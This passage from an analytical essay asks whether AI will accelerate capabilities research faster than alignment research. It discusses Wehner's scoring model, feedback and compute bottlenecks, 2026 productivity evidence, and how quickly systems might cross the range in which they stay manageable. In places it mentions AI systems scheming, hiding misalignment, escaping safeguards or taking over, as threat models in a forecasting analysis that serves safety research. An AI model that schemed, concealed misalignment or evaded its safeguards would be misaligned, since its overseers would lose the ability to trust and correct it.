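AI systems have yet to gain some research abilities, but they are already speeding up both alignment research and *capabilities research*, which aims to make AI systems stronger. They may not speed up both equally. If capabilities research speeds up first, the strongest systems will approach the manageability limit faster, while alignment research continues at nearly its old pace. This danger led Carlsmith to argue for using AI labour in alignment research.

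Suppose that at today's pace the strongest systems would spend *T* years in the safe-and-useful region. If AI multiplies the pace of capabilities research by *c* and the pace of alignment research by *a*, the alignment research that gets done in the region, in years of work at today's pace, is

*aT* / *c*

Suppose *T* is two years. If AI speeds up only capabilities research, by a factor of ten, there is time for about ten weeks' worth of alignment research. If it speeds up only alignment research by the same factor, there is time for twenty years' worth. If it speeds up both tenfold, there is time for two years' worth, the same as with no speedup. This assumes that the speedups are steady and that systems approach the limit faster in proportion to the speedup in capabilities research. Even an equal speedup leaves laws and institutions less time to respond, because they move at a human pace,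 as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

Jan Wehner (2026), in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, contrasts two imagined worlds. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, and systems improve in one year by as much as they did between 2015 and 2025. Alignment research needs new concepts and has few clear signs of success, so its large speedup comes only in 2032. By then, capabilities researchers have done what would have taken twenty years at the old pace, while alignment researchers have done two years' worth. In the other world, AI helps in 2030 to solve key problems in alignment theory and in understanding how models work internally, while capabilities progress depends mostly on buying more computing power, which extra labour can't replace. By the time AI can speed up capabilities research, in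 2032, people have already solved the key safety problems. The dates are only illustrations, but Wehner does forecast which field will speed up first, and he expects something closer to the first world.

### Wehner's model

Wehner asks which fields of AI research will be first to make ten years' progress, at the present rate, in one year. He compares ten fields, five in safety and five in capabilities. The safety fields are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone), AI control, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The capabilities fields are better algorithms for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from text), methods for the later stages of training, generating training data, agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and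 carry out long tasks), and making models more efficient to train and use.

Each field gets a score *s* from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed the field up more easily. Wehner multiplies each score by a weight *w* for the factor's importance, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights:

score = Σ*ws* / 8.6

The safety fields average 5.21 and the capabilities fields 6.45. In the table below, the weights and the two overall averages are Wehner's. The averages for each factor and the last column, which divides the 1.24 gap among the factors, are calculated from his published scores.

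| Factor | A high score means | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Insight or engineering | Work is mostly engineering | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Data availability | Plenty of papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Feedback quality | Success is easy to verify | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
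| Compute or labour | Labour, not computing power, is the bottleneck | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Scheming risk | Scheming AI would do little damage | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Company incentive | Companies want to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Weighted average | | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Wehner skimmed papers from each field, read AI-written reports on its day-to-day work and gave his own scores. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for scores and took a weighted average, with his own counting for five-eighths. For data availability, he also counted papers on Google Scholar, and for insight, he had a small Claude model rate ten papers per field. The work took him about a week, and he asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

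Among individual fields, agent scaffolding scores highest at 7.35 and alignment theory lowest at 4.04. Pre-training scores only 5.37 because it needs so much computing power, and it is the only capabilities field that any safety field outscores. The highest-scoring safety fields are tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78). This is somewhat hopeful, since those two fields help people find out how capable systems can become while staying manageable, and raise that limit. If the ranking is right, AI will help people manage existing systems well before it helps much with the theory of aligning far stronger ones.

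### What carries the result

Feedback quality and compute affect Wehner's forecast most, the first in favor of capabilities research and the second in favor of safety research. Leaving out feedback quality and averaging the other factors gives 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities, which is practically a tie. Leaving out compute instead gives 4.03 and 7.27. (These figures, and the others in the next few paragraphs, are again arithmetic on Wehner's scores.) His forecast therefore depends on whether the ease of measuring progress in capabilities research outweighs its dependence on computing power.

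His choice of weights doesn't favour his conclusion. Equal weights would give averages of 4.34 for safety and 7.02 for capabilities, a gap more than twice as large, because his heavy weight on compute helps safety. Putting even more weight on compute could reverse the forecast. Doubling the weight on compute and halving the weight on feedback gives 6.16 for safety and 5.81 for capabilities.

If 30% of the time on a capabilities project is spent waiting for experiments to run, AI labour can speed the project up by a factor of 3.3 at most. Wehner adds that extra labour can go into designing better experiments and more efficient training, which would reduce the waiting time.

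A weighted average also handles bottlenecks badly, because a high score on one factor makes up for a low score on another. Alignment theory gets 10 out of 10 for needing hardly any computing power, and this supplies 72% of its total. But low computing needs help little if nobody can tell whether a theoretical result is right. A weighted geometric mean, which gives low scores more influence, would cut alignment theory's total from 4.04 to 2.67 and pre-training's from 5.37 to 4.63.

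The exercise is most useful for locating disagreements. Wehner published a version of the model that lets readers enter their own numbers, so critics can change a score they think is wrong and see how much the result changes. But the model can't provide evidence for the scores. The gap of 1.24 has no unit, and nothing connects it to a number of months or to the probability that capabilities research speeds up first. The chatbots' ratings add little independent support, because the chatbots presumably learned from the same literature that Wehner skimmed.

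Readers also noted omissions. Ben West suggested that some fields can use large amounts of mediocre work. A large number of mediocre ideas for improving pre-training would probably be worthless, but thousands of examples of an AI planting a back door in code would help AI control researchers, even if the back doors would fool only amateurs. Wehner agreed, and thought this would favour control research and tests for dangerous capabilities, though it would also favour data generation.

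A commenter on the post pointed out that its forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. The fields on Wehner's list all improve the current kind of language model, and none covers work like inventing the transformer, the network design these models use. Wehner conceded that his forecast would matter much less if very capable AI comes from some other approach. Capabilities research would then also have to wait for new insights.

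### Would longer tasks slow capabilities research down?

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected to the forecast because he thought there was a significant chance that the AI systems doing the research would not be scheming, in which case alignment research might keep up with capabilities research. He suggested a forecast with two peaks, one for each possibility, because an average of the two would describe neither. Wehner accepted the suggestion in principle but said that scheming wasn't the main cause of his result. His numbers support this, since the averages without the scheming factor are 5.40 and 6.34.

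Shah's other objection concerns the length of tasks. Capabilities researchers can currently test whether a change has improved a model by giving it tasks that take minutes or hours. Future systems will do nearly all such tasks perfectly and still fail at tasks that take months, so researchers will need much longer tests to improve them. If each test takes a week, a team can make at most 52 successive improvements a year, whereas hour-long tests would allow thousands. Shah expects many kinds of alignment research to keep working with tasks of minutes or hours.

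Wehner had rated the two sides almost equally on task length. He said he was happy to defer to Shah, who he said could see more of this research, but he asked why capabilities tasks should be longer and whether the argument held for every field. Shah answered that it didn't hold for efficiency research or pre-training. Efficiency researchers hold the model's ability constant, so they don't need to measure it again, and pre-training already has a good measure that is easy to run, which is how well a model predicts text. He thought researchers in all other fields would increasingly have to make their tests faster or find a substitute that was easier to run. On reflection, he said the point belonged under feedback quality.

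That move matters because feedback has two and a half times the weight of task length. If Shah is right about the three remaining capabilities fields, and they come to score no better on feedback than the average safety field does now, the lead Wehner finds for capabilities falls by half, from 1.24 to 0.62.

Other evidence supports Shah's premise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that research benchmarks miss real-world bottlenecks, such as the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic improvement worked. By contrast, each trial in Anthropic's August experiment on alignment failures took about half an hour of training.

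But quick alignment experiments have a weakness that Shah himself describes. A central question in alignment is whether a system behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it can take over. The natural test is to let it become powerful enough to do so and see what it does. That would take extremely long and risk an actual takeover, so researchers rely on shorter substitutes. Capabilities researchers use substitutes too, but they can eventually check them by giving the finished model months of real work. Alignment researchers can't safely run the equivalent check, so their experiments may well run faster and still leave more doubt about the conclusion.

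### Metrics, experiments and arguments

Wehner took his feedback factor partly from Carlsmith, who sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a precise measurement has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether an explanation fits the rest of the data. Experts mostly agree on the answers because they can run further experiments or check the mathematics. In "conceptual research", they can do neither before someone has to decide, so they can only think about the work and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, and he thinks humans have a weak record of settling such questions.

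The categories depend on how people evaluate the work, not on the skill used to produce it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because others could test its predictions.

Capabilities research is known for work that improves measurable numbers, though it also involves judgement about which experiments to run and what their results mean. Alignment research contains all three kinds of work. Reducing how often a model flatters its users means improving a number. Finding that a model trained to write insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways is normal science. Deciding which dangers to prepare for, or whether the evidence makes a convincing case that a system is safe, is largely conceptual. The lag that Wehner predicts should therefore be small for some alignment research and large for the rest, a difference that an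 overall average would hide.

Carlsmith thinks experimental alignment research compares well with other sciences. Researchers can run a model as often as they like and look inside it, and they don't have to wait for cells to grow. Their experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities research. But he allows that if ordinary pre-training turned out to produce scheming models, researchers might have to repeat pre-training many times to find a version that doesn't, which would be very expensive.

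He also takes some comfort from the fact that bad feedback hurts capabilities research too. Models that cheat on coding tests or flatter their users get in the way of that research, and companies that want AI to design drugs or plan a business have every reason to fix the problem. But while a company can try again if such a flaw ruins a training run, it may not get a second attempt if the flaw is in its argument that a powerful system is safe. A general solution could also come too late, because companies may get good performance on vague tasks by training ever stronger systems on precise ones until the skill carries over. Alignment research would then get its help from systems that are more likely to scheme.

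AI may automate conceptual work sooner than this suggests. Carlsmith found that leading models in 2025 were already better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. But even in more formal subjects, it can be hard to judge whether a problem is well chosen. David Demitri Africa records a colleague's view that AI will be slower to speed up theoretical computer science than machine learning. It is hard to verify that someone has turned a messy problem into the right abstract one, whereas in machine learning, trying many things partly replaces intuition.

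How much a lag in conceptual research would matter depends on when people need that research. Carlsmith expects them to need it to make superintelligence safe, but he is cautiously optimistic that they can build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing far more of the experimental work they already do. That work could include testing ways to judge conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. If Carlsmith is right, it matters most whether AI speeds up capabilities research before *experimental* alignment research. The gap between those two is narrower in Wehner's model, which gives alignment theory 4.04 and the other four safety fields an average of 5.50.

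### Evidence from 2026

Several people share Wehner's expectation. Lermen (2026) predicts in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that automation will speed up capabilities "asymmetrically faster than alignment". Chan and colleagues say more cautiously that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. There are fewer measurements than opinions, and Chan and colleagues wrote in March that it was unclear whether AI had improved safety teams' productivity more or less than other teams'.

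The 2026 experiments fit Carlsmith's division by kind of feedback better than a simple division between capabilities and alignment. Claude did well on scored tasks in both fields and failed at open-ended questions, whether or not they were close to alignment research. This supports Wehner's emphasis on feedback but doesn't show that his average scores for the two fields are right.

Anthropic reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May, but a company-wide figure can't show whether AI sped up capabilities research before alignment research. Anthropic's automation index draws on more detailed data. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people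 and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Anthropic could use these categories to compare safety tasks with the rest, although the comparison would still rely on Claude to rate its own role in the work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. Safety computing was therefore about twice as likely as other computing to be AI-driven, whatever the overall AI-driven share was. If that share was 20%, for example, then 40% of safety computing was AI-driven, compared with 19% of the rest. This is indirect evidence against the idea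 that safety researchers are slow to adopt AI.

It doesn't show that they gain more from it, because safety experiments tend to be small, so the agents running them may account for a larger share of the cost. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort on safety research, some of which relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

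Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how much AI helps safety research compared with capabilities research. The cheapest way is to ask staff how much AI helps them and compare the answers of, for example, the safety and pre-training teams. But METR found in earlier research that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. If safety and capabilities researchers misjudge their gains in different directions, a survey could be wrong about which group gains more. A randomised trial would be better. Researchers from both groups would do tasks typical of their field, with and without AI, and other experts would grade the results without knowing which were produced with AI. Such trials are expensive, and Chan and colleagues note that most existing tests cover software engineering, so someone would first have to design good safety tasks.

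Even if AI were equally good at both kinds of research, companies could still speed them up unequally. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that computing power a lab uses for safety is not available for serving customers or developing more capable AI. Once AI does much of the research, how a company divides its computing power largely determines how much of each kind gets done. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of them in safety, and adds AI labour equivalent to another 900. If safety gets 12% of that labour, effort on safety grows to 6.4 times its original level, while effort on everything else grows to 10.9 times. If progress kept pace with effort, a safe-and-useful region that would have taken two years to cross without the AI labour would allow only about 14 months' worth of alignment research at the original pace. To get the full two years' worth, the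 company would have to give safety 20% of the new labour, matching its share of the human researchers.

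## How fast, and in what jumps, would progress cross the region?

These examples assume that progress takes two years to cross the safe-and-useful region. The actual time depends on how wide the region is, which nobody has measured, and on how fast the strongest systems improve, which researchers can partly measure. Even if progress is slow, a large jump from one model to the next could skip the region, leaving developers with no model that is both useful and manageable. Small steps would give them several such models, though only for a short time if progress is fast.

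### The current speed

According to Epoch AI, the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put it at about 8 points a year before and 15 after. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, again a rise of about 15 points a year. At this pace, a region 14 points wide would last about a year.

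Estimates of how fast METR's time horizon is growing agree less well. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. It later corrected an error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated about four months. If crossing the region meant a sixteenfold rise in time horizon, or four doublings, it would take 12 months at the fastest of these rates, 16 months at four months per doubling and 26 months at the slowest. METR's tasks are also now too easy to measure the best systems well, so it is hard to tell which rate currently holds.

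### How large the steps have been

Most record-setting models beat the previous record by a small margin. On Epoch AI's list, the median of the eleven steps from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 2 points, and the largest was 3.2. At 14 points a year, 2 points is about seven weeks of progress. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* similarly reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks.

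Scores rose in much larger steps with the first reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, and o1-mini, which scored 136.6, on the same day. In December, o1 scored 142.7. The steps from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini and from o1-mini to o1 were each more than 6 points, or about a year of progress at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. If the region were 3 points wide, steps of 2 points would always leave at least one model inside it, but steps of 6 points would have an even chance of skipping it.

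The list combines several companies' models, and the steps between one company's models can be larger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points more than Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points more than Opus 4.8 but raised the overall record by less than 1 point, because OpenAI already had a model at almost the same level. A company that uses only its own models for alignment research could therefore skip a region in which a competitor has a model. These comparisons are approximate, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent models are often 4 to 6 points wide.

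Release dates also don't show how far ahead companies are internally. Claude Mythos Preview isn't among the record-setters, though it was making Anthropic's training code 52 times faster in April. OpenAI had preliminary evidence of Astra's cyber ability about four weeks before it began releasing the model. At the current pace, a four-week lead amounts to about 1 point, and a six-month lead would amount to 7. A system could then pass the manageability limit inside a company months before it appeared on a public chart. But developers save copies of a model during training, and these are closer together in capability than the released models, so one of them may fall inside a region that the releases skip.

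### A jump that an index can hide

An index that averages many abilities can rise smoothly while one of them jumps. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten abilities. If one rises by 20 points and the other nine don't change, the index rises by 2, which looks like the gain from an ordinary new model. If the ability that jumped lets a system escape its safeguards, the system may have crossed the whole region in that step.

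Astra shows some of this unevenness, which isn't visible in its overall score of 166. On Epoch AI's separate scales, it set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The clearest sudden rise in 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which systems must work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the test was released in March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% for the leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 63% in September. Over the same six months, the top score on the Epoch index rose by about 7 points, in line with its trend.

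Part of this suddenness comes from measuring success as a percentage. The *odds* of success roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September, so the underlying ability may have improved quite steadily. Three scores are too few to establish this, and the first is so close to zero that a few more successes would change the calculated growth rate. The jump still matters in practice, because a system that succeeds once in 200 attempts is of little use for research or for an attack, while one that succeeds more than half the time may be useful for both.

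The same Astra model also scored 99.9% on the same day when it ran in different software, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. Better elicitation can therefore produce a large jump without any new training, and new software may move a model out of the region after a developer has found it to be inside.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems that speed up AI research shorten the time spent in the region, because progress gets faster as the systems improve. Greenblatt proposed a way to describe this speed-up in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, written around the end of 2024. By his definition, an AI gives a 3x labour acceleration if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times as fast. The baseline is employees with only the AI systems of January 2023. This assumes that the company can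 spend as much on AI assistance as on salaries, and that staff have had about six months to learn to use the systems.

| Level | Greenblatt's guess at what the systems are like | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Like a weak junior engineer, but fast, persistent and very knowledgeable | About 1.6x |
| 10x | Like a median engineer at a leading AI company, though less robust | About 3.2x |
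| Better than top experts | Ahead of top experts in virtually all cognitive work, and at least twice as fast | Very unclear, perhaps 15x |
| Generally superhuman | Far more capable than people at virtually all cognitive work | No estimate |

Overall progress speeds up less than labour does for two reasons. Greenblatt assumes that only two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software, with the rest coming from more computing power. Researchers who work faster also spend more of their time waiting for experiments. If labour speeds up by a factor of *Y*, and waiting cancels a share *b* of the gain, overall progress speeds up by

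3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (1 − *b*)(*Y* − 1)]

With *Y* = 3 and *b* = 25%, this gives 1.6. His figure of 3.2 for a 10x labour acceleration implies that *b* has risen to about 39%. With no waiting, the speedups would be 1.8 and 4.6, and if waiting cancelled half the gain, they would be 1.4 and 2.8. His estimates therefore depend quite heavily on how strongly computing power limits research.

A reader of the post pointed out a gap in the definition. Companies use AI systems to generate training data and rate other models' answers, which employees would never do by hand. Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only work that employees might do or would typically do. The reader answered that an AI that was mediocre at employees' work could still be extremely good at producing new training tasks, and progress would then speed up far more than its level at employees' work suggests, though the reader thought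 this was not very likely in the short term.

He expected 3x systems to arrive more than a year before generally superhuman ones, but was unsure how smooth progress between them would be. Even if he is right, developers may have much less than a year in the region, because systems probably become unmanageable well below general superhuman ability and may not yet be useful enough for alignment research when they first reach 3x.

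### The time in the region under acceleration

A region that would take two years to cross at today's pace would take 15 months if overall progress sped up to 1.6 times that pace before systems entered the region, and stayed at that rate. At 3.2 times today's pace, it would take seven and a half months.

The pace may also keep rising during the crossing. Suppose it doubles with every year's worth of progress. The first year's worth then takes 8.7 months, the next takes half as long, and the whole crossing takes 13 months. In general, if the region holds *T* years' worth of progress at today's pace, and the pace doubles with every *P* years' worth, the time in the region is

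(*P* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*P*))

| Pace of progress | Region of two years' worth | Region of four years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace throughout | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1.6x throughout | 15 months | 30 months |
| 3.2x throughout | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 15x throughout | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Doubles with each year's worth of progress | 13 months | 16 months |

In the last row, each further year's worth of progress takes half as long as the one before. Doubling the width of the region therefore adds only three months, and systems cross a region of any width in less than 17.4 months.

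Extra time is therefore easier to gain at the beginning of the region than at the end. If better safeguards raise the manageability limit by half a year's worth of progress, they add five to six weeks to the 13 months. If researchers find a way to get substantial help from systems that are weaker by the same amount, they gain six months, because progress has not yet accelerated at that point.

Faster progress can also make the steps larger. If companies kept setting records every seven weeks while progress ran at 3.2 times today's pace, the typical step would grow from 2 points to more than 6, about the size of the jumps to the first reasoning models. Companies would have to release models about three times as often to keep the steps at their current size.

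### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI automates AI research, progress could accelerate without extra hardware. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find but also produces better AI researchers, and progress can accelerate if the second effect is stronger. If this compressed five years of progress into one, systems would cross a region that would have taken two years in about five months.

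In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for acceleration to be *self-sustaining*, meaning that better AI alone can keep progress speeding up, without more human researchers or computing power. This happens when a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute, leads to a further gain at least as large.

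They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch index. Efficiency and total research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that 1% more research effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency. For one efficiency gain to produce another as large, the 0.065-point increase in ability must raise research productivity by 1%, or about 15% per full point.

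The available evidence gives a lower figure. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure lower still. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

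Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9% a point, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then another of about 0.32%, and so on. The total approaches 2.3%, so feedback eventually more than doubles the effect of the original gain. But each further gain is smaller than the last, and continued fast progress depends on more researchers or computing power. In this case, a region years wide would probably take a year or more to cross.

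The 9% is an average, and the recent figure may be higher. If all of the fourfold gain from AI came in the last 9 of those 16 points, the rate over those 9 would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They cite OpenAI's statement that coding agents' share of its research computing grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. Epoch AI has since found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, because it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year, while the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI measured.

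In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate is a reason to doubt that such an acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2027.

### Spurts and bottlenecks

Even a strong feedback loop might produce only a spurt of progress. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need a tenth as much computing power, the total falls to 55% of what it was, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If it needed none, efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the process that AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this kind, particularly where AI is better at some parts of model training than others.

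They estimate that doubling efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch index, or four months of progress at today's pace. If a doubling came within a few weeks, it could carry systems past a narrow region but not past one that is years wide. Developers might then have a long time with the resulting systems, which would be valuable if the systems were still manageable and dangerous if they were not.

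Computing power may impose a similar limit. Some better algorithms help only in very large training runs, so even excellent automated researchers might have to wait for more chips. Epoch AI calls this argument suggestive but its evidence shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around the problem. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives such limits more weight and predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because adding agents and computing power to a problem brings more repetition and waste. If so, systems would cross the region at roughly today's pace.

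Cunningham and colleagues also think progress may accelerate only on tasks that are easy to verify, such as coding and mathematics. This acceleration would probably extend to hacking, so systems could reach the limit of what people can manage within months, while conceptual alignment research continued at close to its old speed.

### Has the pace already risen?

Anthropic says AI is already speeding up its AI development, though systems can't yet design their successors on their own. A large enough speedup should show up in scores on the Epoch index. Extending the trend since September 2024 gives a top score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, and Astra's 166 is within a point of that. If the pace had doubled at the start of 2026, the trend would have reached about 175 by that date. If it had doubled only in July, that would have added less than 3 points, too few to detect.

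This result also casts doubt on some of Greenblatt's guesses. He tentatively matched 3x systems with a four-hour time horizon and 10x systems with a two-day horizon. METR estimated in May that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is two working days. If such systems gave a 10x labour acceleration, and his conversion were right, overall progress would be about three times as fast as before. Companies may still be learning to use them, but it seems more likely that a two-day horizon on METR's tasks helps research less than he guessed.

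### What the forecasts imply

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the whole sequence. Its first milestone is an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The next is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's judgement about what to investigate and makes human AI researchers unnecessary. The last is superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some simulations, systems go from the second milestone to the last in months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more computing power. The fastest cases usually depend on AI systems' research judgement improving faster than new ideas become harder to find.

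Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The model with his settings gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power.

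If systems become useful enough only around the Automated Coder milestone, and unmanageable some time before superintelligence, Lifland's 30% case leaves at most months in the region. His remaining 40%, in which the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes more than three years, could leave years if systems stay manageable until late in that period. If systems become useful before they can replace a whole coding staff, the region would start earlier, while progress is slower.

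These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after publishing the model.

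In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. A threefold speedup would cut a two-year stay in the region to eight months. Both groups answered before the evidence of 2026.

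## Can developers bring forward the abilities that alignment research needs?

If progress accelerates as systems improve, developers gain more time by entering the safe-and-useful region earlier than by leaving it later. To enter it earlier, they need systems that are good at alignment research while still fairly weak at other things. In Redwood Research's essay on deference, Greenblatt makes it an explicit goal for AI systems to become able to automate safety work sooner, relative to when they reach more dangerous milestones.

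If a new training method brings useful systems forward by twelve months and unmanageable ones by three, the period when systems are useful and still manageable grows by nine months. If it brings both forward by twelve months, that period stays the same length but starts a year sooner, so everyone has a year less to prepare.

### The abilities that may lag

Greenblatt worries about abilities that companies have less reason to improve. These include doing research on messy conceptual problems, foreseeing safety problems, and making strategic decisions with much uncertainty and poor feedback. He also wants good epistemics, meaning habits of thought that lead to accurate beliefs even when nobody can check the answer. The rejection of Claude's papers in the shadow evaluations suggests that research judgement does lag. Systems may also be held back because they lack abilities that nobody has thought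 of.

Companies want AI systems to do some work that is hard to check, and the methods they develop for it may also help with alignment research. But a company can often train a system on easily checked tasks and wait for the skill to carry over to harder-to-check work, which may happen only once the system is far more capable than that work requires. Customers also pay little for alignment research that doesn't make products more useful. Greenblatt adds that an honest system with good judgment about what is true might conclude that its developer is reckless and tell the staff, which gives the developer a reason to train it not to.

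He gives three reasons for bringing these abilities forward. First, AI systems might be able to take over before they can do all the safety work, though he thinks this is unlikely. Second, if developers wait for a lagging ability, they will hand the work to systems that are stronger in other ways, including at reasoning that people can't read. Such systems are more likely to hide misalignment. Third, an earlier handover gives AI systems more time to work before other dangers arrive, such as a rival company's misaligned system.

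The second reason is part of Greenblatt's case for deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required. Besides being less prone to scheming, weaker systems are easier to control while people prepare the handover, and they do less damage if stolen or misused. He also distrusts developers' judgement, because they may use safety as an excuse to keep building stronger systems or deploy a system they know is scheming. If the first trusted systems think a stronger successor would do the work better, they can study that question at length before anyone builds it.

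In the earlier example, a system could take over the research once its general level *G* reached 100 plus the lag of its weakest necessary ability, and people could align systems up to *G* = 130. Suppose conceptual research lags by 60 points and strategy by 40. The handover then has to wait until *G* = 160. If training removes the whole lag in conceptual research, strategy becomes the weakest ability and the handover can come at 140, which is still above the limit of 130. If people also keep the strategic decisions for themselves, as Greenblatt suggests they could for a while, it can come at 100. Improving one ability may therefore achieve little until developers also improve the next weakest or people do that part of the work themselves.

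### Training on research plans and ideas

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, so developers need a way to score them. A program can check code or a formal proof, but it can't judge whether a research plan is good. Greenblatt suggests building training tasks close to real safety research, even if people have to score the attempts at great expense, and collecting large amounts of expert work and feedback. He also wants experiments to test which other kinds of training improve the abilities that matter. Since late 2025, several groups have trained models on research tasks that are hard to check, and some have measured whether the gains carry over to other fields.

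*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) took its scoring criteria from published papers. AI systems read each paper and extracted a research goal and ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model being trained was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which was also given the requirements, then scored the plan by the share of requirements it met. Checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan, so even an equally able copy could provide a useful reward.

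Machine-learning experts compared the original model's plans with the trained model's plans for 100 research goals, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. A version trained only on medical papers scored 15% higher than the original model on machine-learning goals and 17.5% higher on goals from recent preprints in other subjects. Some of what it learned was therefore useful outside medicine, though AI systems rather than people gave these scores.

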